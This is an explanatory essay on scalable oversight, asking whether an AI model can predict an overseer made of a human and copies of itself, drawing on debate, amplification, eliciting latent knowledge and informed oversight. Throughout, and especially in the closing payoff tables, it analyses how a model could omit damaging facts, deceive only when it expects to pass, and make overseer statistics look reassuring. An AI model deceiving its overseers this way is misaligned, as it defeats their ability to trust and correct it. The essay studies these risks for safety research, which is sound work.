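# Can an AI system model an overseer that is assisted by copies of itself?

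## The overseer, its copies and the system being overseen

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. One family of proposals gives the human supervisor AI assistants, and the most readily available assistant is often another copy of the supervised system. For example, a language model might write a report on a company's accounts after reading the ledgers, the contracts and several thousand emails. A human then reviews the report with help from ten copies of the model, and approves or rejects it. In this example, the company's profit for the year depends on one large sale in December, but a side letter in another folder allows the buyer to return everything in January. The model has read both the sale documents and the letter. An honest report would warn that the profit may disappear, while a report that omitted the letter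 would read better but mislead anyone who relied on it.

The overseer is whoever or whatever judges a system's outputs and so sets its reward or decides whether an output goes through. Here the overseer is the human and the ten assisting copies together. A copy is another run of the same trained network, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but its own input, random sampling and working memory. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models to reason about sound, uses a critic that shares the weights of the model it judges. Copies do not always agree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single run of an AI judge matched the majority verdict of fifty runs only 86.6% of the time. A false approval occurs when the overseer approves an answer that the system has the information to know is wrong, such as the report without the side letter.

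### From approval to reward

Write x for the task, y for the report and V(x, y) for the verdict, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights θ so as to raise

J(θ) = E[V(x, y)],

the average verdict over the tasks and over the reports that a model with weights θ writes. In practice the model writes several reports on the same accounts, the overseer judges each one, and an update to the weights makes the approved reports more probable and the rejected ones less so. Truth appears nowhere in the formula except through V. Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers commonly train a second model on a sample of them and let this reward model supply the signal, a procedure that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's research plan. With copies on the panel V also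 depends on θ, because every update to the writer changes its assistants too, unless the developer freezes them at an earlier version.

Developers want AI help because some outputs are too long or too difficult for a person to judge alone. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a human can quickly tell whether the flaw is real. The same is true of the accounts, where nobody will read every email, but anyone who sees the side letter can work out how it affects the profit. AI systems already help review software. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they wanted automated review because the volume of AI-written code quickly outgrows thorough human checking.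 In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a review model reads all of the company's internal pull requests (proposed code changes), and that the reviewer and the code writer are part of the same model.

That is review of finished work, but some developers also train on a model's judgments of itself. *SIGMA* (2026), a method for teaching a model to follow a written specification, takes its rewards from the model acting as its own judge. Using copies of a model to help a human judge outputs that people could not judge alone goes a step further. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. The accounts case combines elements that so far exist mostly separately.

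AI help can also make a human overseer worse at catching errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-relevant tasks. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, committees of three unassisted raters answered correctly 36.7% of the time. Committees that saw the model's top three candidate answers were correct 20.6% of the time on those questions, although they did better than unassisted committees on the questions Sonnet got right. These are observational comparisons, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop. But if a human who relies on the copies picks up their blind spots, the writer can also predict the human's verdict more easily, because the writer has the same blind spots.

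### Voting, amplification and debate

The simplest team is a jury, in which each of the ten copies reads the report separately and votes, and the human follows the majority or looks more closely when the vote is split. Voting evens out random errors in single runs but does much less about errors that the runs share. If every copy skips the folder with the side letter, for example, all ten vote for the wrong answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore warns against treating majority voting as a general cure for unreliable AI judges. If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, the share of correct votes among n copies has the same variance as it would among n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are equivalent to fewer than two independent voters.

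*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a human breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes these to copies of the current model and combines the replies. For the accounts, the human might ask one copy whether the December invoices match the deliveries and another whether any document lets a buyer return goods. The model then learns to give the answer that the whole team gave, which makes the next team more capable, and the cycle repeats. The paper also proposes using the team's judgement as a reward, as in the accounts case. The experiments covered five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding distances in a graph, and used a hand-written program in place of the human. They did not test whether people can split up messy real work in this way.

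Debate sets copies of a system against each other. In the game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two systems take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. One copy might defend the accounts report while another attacks it, and the attacker needs only to produce the side letter. In the paper's example, a novice at the board game Go cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, but can watch a second copy of AlphaZero play against it to the end of the game and count the score. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

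### Honest answers and approved answers

All these arrangements aim to produce a model that reports what it knows. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, contrasts this aim with another policy a model might learn. He imagines an AI system trained jointly to make money for its owner and to answer questions about the world. The system buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, having inferred that executives of the two companies have been in talks for a month. Under the intended policy, it answers honestly from what it knows, so an owner who asks will hear about the merger and the talks. Under the instrumental policy, it gives whatever answer the training process will score well, true or not, for instance by predicting what a human would have said.

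Training may fail to separate the honest policy from the instrumental one, which predicts what a human would answer. The developer can train only on questions that humans answer reliably, and on these the two policies give the same answers. They differ on questions like the one about the merger. Christiano adds two reasons why training might even favour the instrumental policy. If the training answers contain predictable errors, a policy that reproduces them scores better than an honest one. And a system that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that ability, while honest answering may require it to learn how to translate its knowledge into words.

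In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named two question-answerers of these kinds. The direct translator puts the system's knowledge into human terms. The human simulator reports what the overseer would conclude from the evidence the overseer sees. Asked whether the profit is secure, a direct translator mentions the side letter. A human simulator mentions it only if the human and the ten copies would have found it, so adding copies to the panel changes what the simulator has to work out.

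None of this requires the model to have a hidden ambition. Christiano often has in mind a model that games its score as an end in itself, rather than as a way to gain influence. A sycophantic policy is a weaker case still, because it favours what the evaluator likes with or without a plan. Reward models, for example, tend to favour long responses, and Shah and colleagues suspect that tired raters also use length as a rule of thumb. They count an "instinctive" bias in a model as misalignment but distinguish it from deception, in which a policy misleads the overseer on purpose and prefers honesty when it expects to be caught.

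If the developer announced that a copy would open every folder, a model with a deceptive policy would start including the side letter, but a model that had only learned to favor good news would keep writing rosy reports until enough rejections trained the habit away. An overseer that is hard to predict can therefore deter deception immediately, while an unplanned habit changes only with how often the overseer actually rejects reports.

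### What it means to model the overseer

Exact simulation reproduces the overseer's computation step by step, and therefore its verdict in every case. The writer of the accounts report would have to simulate what each of the ten copies reads and concludes, including the random choices in its sampling, and then how the human reacts to all ten. If a copy uses as much computation to read the report as the writer used to write it, simulating the ten copies takes ten times the computation the writer used, and simulating the human takes more.

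Verdict prediction only estimates whether the overseer will approve an output, without reproducing how the overseer decides. A finance director who has been through many audits can often tell which entries the auditors will query without seeing their reasoning. Iterated amplification depends on something similar. The model learns to match the answers of a team that contains its own copies, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it might reach those answers by a quite different method from the team's. This worked on their five tasks, but each task had a correct answer that the model could learn to compute for itself. Predicting where a team will make mistakes may be much harder than predicting where it will be right.

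Training can also leave a model with habits that happen to suit its overseer's tastes, without the model predicting the overseer's reactions when it runs. In one experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model with 12 billion parameters learned from its own approval of its answers to school mathematics problems. After one round, the approval rate had risen in three of five runs, from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 24%. In the other two runs, approval fell slightly. The model may have estimated its judge's reaction to each answer, but rewarding whatever style of answer tended to pass would be enough to produce this result.

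Much of the dispute over assisted overseers depends on which of these senses of "model" people have in mind. A proof that a system lacks the computing power to simulate the overseer exactly would not show that the overseer's verdicts are hard to estimate, and a system that acts from habit needs no extra computation to predict them.

### What "equally capable" covers

The copies have the same weights as the system they judge, so they are equally capable in that sense, but they can use more computation. Ten copies can use ten times the computation of one, or more if the developer lets each work for longer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), for example, is a model that both writes and checks mathematical proofs, and its developers used additional computation on verification to label proofs that were hard to check. The copies may also benefit from going second, because the system has to commit to its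 report before they begin.

The writer may have more information than the copies, because it has read the emails and they may have only the report. In *SIGMA* the judging model is given the task and the response but never the reasoning that led to the response, and its separate verdicts share no context. An overseer with access to the writer's reasoning might see the step where the writer dropped the side letter. Shah and colleagues set an even higher ideal, which is the feedback a human would give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect.

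Even an overseer more capable than the model it inspects could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Hubinger (2020) makes this point in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, when discussing a human who inspects a model with the help of an earlier version of it. The human is the only member of that team who is not a copy. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of humans and models, compared with 0.60 between those of two models from different companies. The human's independent judgement is probably the part of the verdict that the overseen model can least infer from its own judgement.

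Can the model that wrote the accounts report predict the human and the ten copies well enough to gain by misleading them? Christiano argued in 2021 that this would take a lot of computation, because a model cannot easily simulate other models as large as itself, and that this difficulty pushes it towards honest answers. One reply is that rough predictions are enough, since the model needs only a fair estimate of what the overseer will accept. Another is that the quality of the checks matters more than prediction, because a good check, like those in the soundness theorems for idealised debates, catches a false report even when the model can predict the check exactly.

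## The case that a team of copies cannot be simulated

Christiano made the argument in 2021 while trying to repair a simple method for training models to answer questions honestly. In his example, a model receives video from the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who know what happened next write the training answers. If the model can foresee that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, the intended policy mentions the blackmail when asked, while the instrumental policy leaves it out whenever the people writing the answers would have missed it.

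A model can learn to predict whatever process produces its training labels, including a careful one, so adding carefully labelled examples that involve blackmail does not ensure that the model is honest. The developer cannot add examples that expose the mistakes of the best available labeller, because nobody has a better process for catching them. The data alone will therefore never distinguish an honest model from one that predicts that labeller. Christiano suggested making the labeller require more computation to predict, by having it consult AI systems as large as the model in training.

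### Two labelling processes

The "simple" process in his scheme is a person on the scene who answers questions about what is happening. In the "complex" process, people collect camera footage, answers from many people and traces from computer programs, then do their best to work out the truth, possibly with AI help of the kind used in iterated amplification. They can also judge hypothetical situations generated by a model. For the accounts report, the simple labeller would be a human reviewer working alone, and the complex labeller the same human with ten copies.

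The developer then builds two datasets, the smaller of which contains only questions that the simple labeller answers correctly. Christiano imagined that both labellers would answer these questions independently and the developer would keep a question only if their answers matched exactly. The large dataset adds some cases, perhaps a tenth as many, in which the simple labeller errs and the complex labeller catches the error. A model that predicts the simple labeller gets these extra cases wrong, while an honest model and a model that predicts the complex labeller both get them right. The outcome therefore depends on which of those last two models is easier for training to find.

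Christiano wrote that a model cannot easily represent or simulate another model as large as itself, so it cannot predict the complex labeller by simulating the copies that serve as assistants. It would have to do something trickier, such as working out the equilibria of a game between several peers (an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own). In reply to a reader, he described this as trying to win a multiplayer game with copies of itself.

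Suppose the writer of the accounts report wants to omit the side letter. To get past a lone reviewer, it may only need to know that the reviewer seldom opens the correspondence folder. Ten copies of the writer can work out that a dishonest writer would rely on this, and open the folder. The writer can anticipate this and hide something less obvious, but the copies can anticipate that too. The copies have no fixed habit for the writer to learn, because the best omission depends on where they look, and where they look depends on what they expect the writer to omit.

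Christiano hoped that playing this game would take more machinery than predicting one person, but he did not prove it. He also thought AI help was the only scalable way to make the complex process meaningfully more complex. Extra cameras and witnesses would not achieve this, because the simple labeller might as well use them too.

### The accounting in bits

Christiano measured difficulty by description length. Under a simplicity prior, a model that takes k bits to specify starts with a probability proportional to 2^(−k), so each additional bit halves that probability. In his illustrative figures, specifying the model's knowledge of the world takes N bits, say a trillion. Adding a part that predicts the simple labeller takes 1,000 more, and one that predicts the complex labeller takes 2,000. Adding one that translates honestly takes 10,000, because it has to encode how words correspond to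 the model's internal concepts.

On these numbers, ordinary training strongly favors predicting the complex labeller, which takes N + 2,000 bits, over answering honestly, which takes N + 10,000. To close the gap, Christiano proposed a network with two heads, output parts that share one world model but extract answers from it separately. Training would treat the network as if it had been specified in two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. The second specifies the other half, on condition that the two heads agree on the small dataset.

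The condition saves bits because it rules out almost every way of completing the world model. Take an honest head and a head that predicts the simple labeller. The second stage has 2^(N/2) possible completions, and the heads agree only in those where people use language correctly. Christiano assumed that a random completion contains such people about as often as a random string of 10,000 bits encodes correct usage, so only a fraction 2^(−10,000) of completions survive. Picking one of the survivors takes N/2 − 10,000 bits, and the total is

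(N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

The honest head saves as much complexity as it adds. Christiano did not think the method could do better than that, since a network can always make its heads agree by copying one into the other. He hoped to remove the bias towards prediction, then use the large dataset to rule out the simplest predictor. The developer requires the first head to answer the large dataset correctly, and requires the two heads to agree only on the small one. The possible pairs of heads then have the following complexities.

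| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Intended | Complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Intended | Intended | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Complex | Complex | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Complex | Intended | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Complex | Simple | At least 2,000 | At most 1,000 (assumed) | At least N + 1,000 |
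| Simple | Any | – | – | Fails on the large dataset |

The pair (intended, simple) takes the fewest bits to specify, and its first head is honest. Two heads that both predict the complex labeller agree automatically, so their agreement rules nothing out and saves no bits. The case against the pair (complex, simple) depends on a separate assumption, that the complex process usually endorses the simple answer on easy questions. Agreement between these heads should then be unsurprising and save few bits. Christiano admitted that this assumption might be "dicey".

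Suppose predicting the simple labeller takes s bits, predicting the complex labeller takes c bits, and honest translation takes h bits. If agreement saves the full h bits, then (intended, simple) takes N + h + s − h = N + s bits, while (complex, complex) takes N + c. The honest pair therefore beats the pair of predictors whenever c is greater than s. It is enough for the copies to make predicting the overseer take more bits than predicting an unassisted person. Prediction can still be feasible, as it plainly is at 2,000 bits in a trillion. Even a difference of 20 bits would favour the honest pair by a factor of about a million.

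This requirement is much weaker than the claim that a model cannot simulate its copies, but it applies only to the network with two heads. In an ordinary network with one head, the copies would have to raise the number of bits needed for prediction from 2,000 to over 10,000 before honesty needed fewer bits.

The saving also has to be nearly complete. If agreement saved only 9,000 bits, (intended, simple) would take N + 2,000 bits and tie with (complex, complex). One reader of the post argued that the saving is 9,000 bits, subtracting the 1,000 bits needed to predict a human from the 10,000 needed to answer correctly. Christiano replied that the subtraction was a mistake, because the number of bits needed to look up what a person says doesn't affect how rarely a person would answer correctly.

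Labelling errors can also erase the honest pair's lead. When the complex process mislabels a case that the model could have labelled correctly, a predictor of that process still matches the label. An honest head that gave the wrong label a 1% chance would lose about 6.6 bits, so roughly 150 such cases would cancel a lead of 1,000 bits. Christiano therefore wanted labels free of any error that the model could identify. If everyone overlooks a hidden chair, the mistake does no harm as long as the model has no information about the chair either. The harmful labels are false approvals, and the assisted overseer has to avoid nearly all of them.

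Christiano himself called the assumptions "somewhat-heroic". In his next post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he wrote that he did not think the modified algorithm had succeeded, though he was still fairly optimistic that some approach could work. Hubinger then worked with him on a follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which identifies many problems with the two-headed scheme and patches some of them.

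### From bits to computation time

In the earlier post, prediction was easy because the model could reuse what it already knew about people. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), Christiano and colleagues instead consider a human simulator that has its own model of people. Such a simulator can still be simpler than honest translation, and a scheme that only stops the system from reusing its knowledge does not prevent it. They therefore looked for a difference between the two policies other than simplicity, such as the time each takes to compute an answer.

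Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, works out what the cameras will show if the system takes a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The developer trains the reporter to minimise

L + λT,

where L measures how bad its answer is, T is the time it takes to compute the answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A direct translator and a human simulator both achieve a perfect L in training, so the one with the lower T wins. The human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning from the evidence to a conclusion, even for a single simple question. The direct translator may only need to look up something that the predictor has already worked out.

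If simulating the human took a fixed amount of computation, the penalty would eventually favor simulation over direct translation, because translating from a larger predictor can take more work. Christiano and colleagues argue that the amount need not be fixed. By this point in their argument, the human has AI assistants, so a reporter that imitates this assisted human has to draw the best conclusions it can from the evidence, which can take a great deal of computation. The direct translator reuses inferences the predictor had to make anyway, and that advantage may grow as systems get bigger.

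The overseer can make this harder by checking answers against each other. It might compare two scenes with nearly identical footage, only one of which shows obvious tampering. A human simulator that treats each scene separately will report tampering in one and deny it in the other. If the overseer chooses the comparisons at random, a dishonest reporter cannot predict which other scenes its answers must be consistent with, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a setting in complexity theory where a weak examiner questions two provers who cannot communicate. In that setting, keeping a false story consistent across both provers is generally infeasible, even with exponential time.

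They do not claim that either measure is certain to work, and they describe counterexamples in which good simulation still takes little computation. But they find the counterexample to the time penalty more hopeful than earlier ones, and they leave open the search for training questions hard enough to favor honesty. They would also accept a partial success, in which a dishonest reporter uses honest translation only as a shortcut. The trained network would then at least contain a working translator, which other methods might extract.

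The argument that the human simulator must grow came up again in the comments. A reader pointed out that the simulator has to imitate a person who has learned as much as possible from AI helpers. A developer who puts more resources into the predictor can also put more into the helpers, so the simulator should have to become more complex too. The reader asked why the report attributed this growth to computation time and not to description length.

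Christiano agreed that something similar applied to both, and gave two reasons for stressing time. Developers can plausibly keep generating harder computational problems, but there may be an upper limit on how complex a description of the best human understanding can be. He also usually imagined the helpers sharing weights with the predictor, since training large separate helpers would add a lot to the cost. Helpers that share weights contain little complexity that the predictor lacks. He added that these were not differences in kind and that he had no strong views.

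The original accounting still holds when the copies share the accounts writer's weights, because the writer has limited computation for each report and cannot fit ten full runs of itself into one. It needs a shortcut, and training has to find that shortcut and store it in the weights, which takes extra bits. The limit on running time therefore makes an assisted overseer longer to describe. A writer with unlimited time would need hardly any extra bits, because once a description includes the writer's weights, an instruction to run them on ten more folders adds almost nothing to its length.

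### How far the overseer can outspend the model

Christiano thought the overseer could use vastly more computation per example than the model. A fairly small number of high-quality labels might be enough to rule out the bad reporters, so the developer can afford to spend a great deal on each one. If the budget for oversight is B, the number of labels is n and the model uses C to produce an answer, the overseer can outspend the model by a factor of

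B / (nC).

Suppose that training the model takes as much computation as a trillion of its answers, and the developer sets aside an extra one per cent for oversight. With 10,000 labels, the overseer can use a million times as much computation on each label as the model uses on an answer. With a billion labels, it can use only ten times as much. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives both numbers of labels as hypothetical examples, and aims for a method that adds only a small amount to the computation of ordinary training.

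Nobody knows how many labels honest translation would need. Christiano and colleagues suggest in the report that the reporter may need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those in which honest translation is complicated relative to the predictor. The overseer would then have the least computation per label in these cases, where it needs computation most.

The factor also shrinks if developers replace the overseer with something that takes less compute. If a reward model scores most of the accounts reports, the writer gains by predicting the reward model, which may take a single run, while the full panel takes ten runs and a human. The copies then hinder prediction only for the sample of reports that the panel itself judges.

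### What its proponents concede

Christiano's biggest concern about the original argument was that predicting the simple labeller might require tricks of similar complexity. No practical model can simulate a person's brain cell by cell, so even predicting an unassisted human requires shortcuts. If those shortcuts extend to AI assistants with little added complexity, the gap between c and s closes and the honest pair loses its lead. Large language models learn from text by many authors, including groups of people arguing and negotiating, so what they learn for predicting one person may well cover much of what predicting a team requires.

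The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest in early 2022, did not resolve this comparison. Entrants submitted 197 proposals for getting systems to report what they know. In several of its counterexamples, ARC again assumed that simulating the human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, so a human simulator could do the extra work of getting around a new penalty and still be simpler and faster than an honest translator.

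When a reader asked about the guarantees in his survey of 11 proposals, Hubinger conceded that amplification does not guarantee an overseer stronger than the model. The overseer can be at least as strong as the assisted human whose answers the model learns to match, but the trained model may turn out stronger or weaker than that assisted human. In the accounts case, a developer might freeze the ten copies at last month's version and keep training the writer, which could then surpass them.

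To stop a model from undermining its future oversight, Hubinger relied on verifying that the model is myopic rather than on the overseer's strength. A myopic model cares only about the answer it is giving now and has no reason to plan against later checks. A myopic writer could still omit the side letter to get this month's report approved.

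## The case that a rough model of the overseer is enough

To get this month's report approved, the writer has to know whether the human and the ten copies will notice the missing side letter, but not how each copy will reach its conclusion. If a fair estimate of the verdict is enough, the computation needed to simulate ten copies does little to deter the writer.

Much of this case comes from Christiano and colleagues themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is written as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a plausible model that performs perfectly in training but later gives false answers. Several of the breaker's moves depend on how little a dishonest reporter has to compute.

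### Approximate reasoning can match every training answer

In one round, the builder asks a person to operate the machinery that guards the diamond and try to fool a second person watching the video. The operator, who knows the plan, supplies the labels. Suppose a person could think of any of a hundred vulnerabilities in the camera software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9 in the plan. The observer is just as able but thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion gets the label wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

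The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses human concepts but reasons better than the observer did. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. Perfect reasoning would take an impossible amount of computation, but the reporter only has to reason as well as it can. If the predictor correctly predicted that the video would look normal, it must have worked out the trick with the camera, and a reporter of similar ability should work it out too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator also answers wrongly. Either way, the direct translator does no better than the dishonest reporter on any training example. The dishonest reporter fails only later, when the system exploits something outside human concepts, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

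This reporter may do less work than the name "human simulator" suggests. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post about the problem, points out that such a reporter need not want to please anyone or represent a person. It may just reason from the evidence to an answer, much as a person would. This is especially easy for a writer whose overseers are its own copies, because it can read its draft as if it had never opened the correspondence folder and check whether anything looks wrong. That takes about one run, and the result is a reasonable first guess at what all ten copies will conclude.

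Better assistants do not remove the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues grant the builder AI assistants that honestly teach the human whatever they can, and the breaker still has a counterexample. A model may learn some things in training with much less computation than anyone would need to explain them. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The dishonest reporter then reasons with the best concepts that the assisted human can learn within the available budget, and leaves out whatever those concepts don't cover. Copies of the writer share its predictive skill, but they may not be able to explain what they know to the human.

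### Hard cases may never come up in training

The penalty on computation time was supposed to favour honesty because an assisted overseer draws the best conclusions it can, and imitating that takes computation. The breaker replies that how much it takes depends on the training questions. If those questions are easy, imitating the overseer takes a roughly fixed amount, and the penalty again favours imitation once the predictor is large enough.

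A hard question helps only if honest translation answers it with less computation or more accurately than imitation does. The world contains very hard inference problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but both reporters may well fail at that one. The developer needs questions that are hard for the assisted human and that the predictor has already solved to make its predictions.

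Ordinary training data may contain few cases where the honest report differs from the one that gets approved. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 companies in the training set have no hidden side letters. In those 990 cases, the honest report is the one that gets approved, so the writer can predict approval without modeling the copies. The writer's ability to predict the panel matters only in the other ten. Still, this counterexample is weaker than the previous one, because the developer chooses the training questions and can look for harder ones.

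### Knowing the verdict before the facts

The builder next penalizes the reporter for all the computation it relies on, including the predictor's computation of the values the reporter reads. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond. A human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, in case a later clue reveals the theft, such as a tear in a fake screen the robber put up.

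A reporter under this pressure looks for reasons to stop early. The breaker imagines one that stops when it finds a good argument either that the diamond will stay in the room or that the human will believe it will. If the second test ever saves time in training, the reporter may learn to use it. Suppose a competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. When the robber tampers with the camera, the predictor has not yet worked out whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that the human will not believe in a theft. The reporter therefore answers that the diamond is safe and stops. Christiano and colleagues add that it could stop even sooner, once it finds that the human is unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is gone.

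This is their most damaging counterexample to the copies argument, because predicting the overseer's verdict takes less computation than working out the truth. In the accounts case, nobody knows in December whether the buyer will return the goods in January. But if the copies receive only the report and the sales ledger, the writer already knows that none of them will raise the side letter. It can therefore predict all ten verdicts without simulating the copies' reasoning. This shortcut works only if the writer can foresee what the copies will see, so a developer could remove it by choosing at random, after the writer has finished, which folders they open.

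### Equal ability and unequal information

The observer in the camera example lost to an operator of the same ability. The operator had to find one way to tamper, while the observer had to guess which of a hundred the operator had chosen. An observer with three guesses has a 3% chance of including the operator's choice, number 9, and ten observers guessing independently have a 26% chance that at least one of them includes it. Ten copies could instead divide the list and check ten vulnerabilities each, which would be certain to cover number 9.

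Dividing the work stops helping when the list is long enough. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues consider a person who writes some text and encrypts it. An identical person who sees only the encrypted text would need exponentially long to recover the original. If the key has 128 bits, ten copies searching in parallel shorten the search only as much as removing about three bits from the key would. The side letter lies between these extremes. It is one document among several thousand, so a panel with access to the whole archive and enough computation can find it.

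Christiano had earlier raised this difficulty as the problem of informed oversight. The Arbital wiki entry *Informed oversight* states it formally. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A, which produces an action y and receives the reward B(y). B wants A to do its best to maximise some value U(y). If A cannot improve on B(y) as an estimate of U(y), it maximises U by maximising its reward. But this condition can fail even when B is smarter, because A may have had thoughts while choosing y that B never has.

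For example, A might solve a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submit only part of its answer. B can also solve the puzzle, but most of its solutions will not match A's part, so B cannot tell whether that part belongs to any complete solution. Another of the wiki's examples uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. If B wants a string that the function produces from a certain kind of input, A can choose such an input and compute the string, but B cannot tell that string from a random one.

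As a comment on the entry notes, A could easily prove in both examples that it had done what B wanted, by showing the full solution or the input. But if B wants a string that did *not* come from such an input, A has no short proof that it complied, though there may be a short proof that it didn't. The same problem arises with a report that treats the December profit as secure. The writer cannot briefly prove that no document lets the buyer return the goods, although a single letter allowing returns would disprove the claim. The overseer therefore needs evidence against the report, which a dishonest writer has no reason to offer.

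One reply is to let the overseer see the reasoning that produced the answer, so that B could use everything A knew. But according to the wiki entry, B would then have to understand something about how A's mind works. Copies have an advantage here because they memorised whatever the writer memorised in training. They lack what the writer read and worked out for this report, but a log of the files it opened, together with its written reasoning, would supply much of that. The log would show that the writer opened the side letter, but not how the writer interpreted it. A network can also carry out steps that it never writes down, and a copy can't read those steps from the network's internal activity just because it has the same weights.

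The developer could also reward the writer for explaining itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's suggestion to reward an agent for the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. He points out that this fails when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. If mentioning the side letter adds one point for informativeness but lowers the evaluation by three, the writer gets a higher reward by leaving it out.

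### When a guess is good enough

An overseer can be uninformed and still make deception a bad bet. Let an honest report be worth 0 to the writer, let a false approval gain G, and let being caught cost L. A false report that passes with probability p is worth

pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 0.9. Stakes like these can arise without any special punishment. Suppose training gives 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and honest reports pass nine times in ten. Compared with the honest average, a false report that passes gains 0.1 and one that fails loses 0.9, which is the same ratio of nine to one.

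Now suppose that 30% of false reports would pass. A writer that deceives in every case averages 0.3 − 6.3 = −6 per case. But suppose it can mark 10% of cases as safe and is right about 95% of those. If it deceives only in those cases, it averages 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.5 per marked case.

| Policy | False reports per 100 cases | Share that pass | Total payoff if L = 9 | Total payoff if L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
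| Always honest | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Always deceives | 100 | 30% | −600 | +16 |
| Deceives only in marked cases | 10 | 95% | +5 | +9.4 |

This writer is a mediocre predictor overall. It is right about 9.5 of the ten marked cases and 69.5 of the other ninety, an accuracy of 79%, compared with 70% for always guessing "caught". It also misses about two thirds of the cases in which it could have deceived safely. None of this affects its success at deceiving, which depends on being right in the few cases where it acts. An experiment that measured only a model's overall accuracy at predicting its overseer could therefore miss the danger.

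The developer's statistics would also be misleading. The overseer catches 70% of false reports when the developer tests it on a random selection, but only 5% of the selective writer's. That is one false report caught in every 200 cases, and the developer might easily take such a low number as a sign of honesty.

When the penalty for being caught is small, the writer doesn't need to predict which deceptions will pass. With L = 0.2, the threshold falls to one in six, and deceiving in every case gains an average of 0.16 per case. This beats deceiving only in the cases the writer marked, because the unmarked cases still pass 23% of the time, which is above the threshold. A sycophantic policy that always leaves out bad news would therefore do well without any model of the overseer.

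### Learning to deceive selectively

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to act only when it expects to succeed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a grading rule that sets a confidence threshold, t, for answering. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models on versions of this rule with t stated in the prompt. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%.

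Their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, did even better on competition mathematics. When it had to answer every problem, it got 27% right, close to the 30% in the example above. When it could decline, its accuracy on the problems it attempted met every target up to 90%. Its average score across the targets was 0.091, while a model that attempted almost everything scored −0.169. But on a test of factual recall, where it got only 8% right when forced to answer, its accuracy on the questions it attempted averaged 37 percentage points below the target. The models were judging their own answers to questions with known solutions, which is different from judging an overseer. Still, the results suggest that a model can choose which questions to attempt in subjects where it has some sense of its chances, and chooses badly without that sense.

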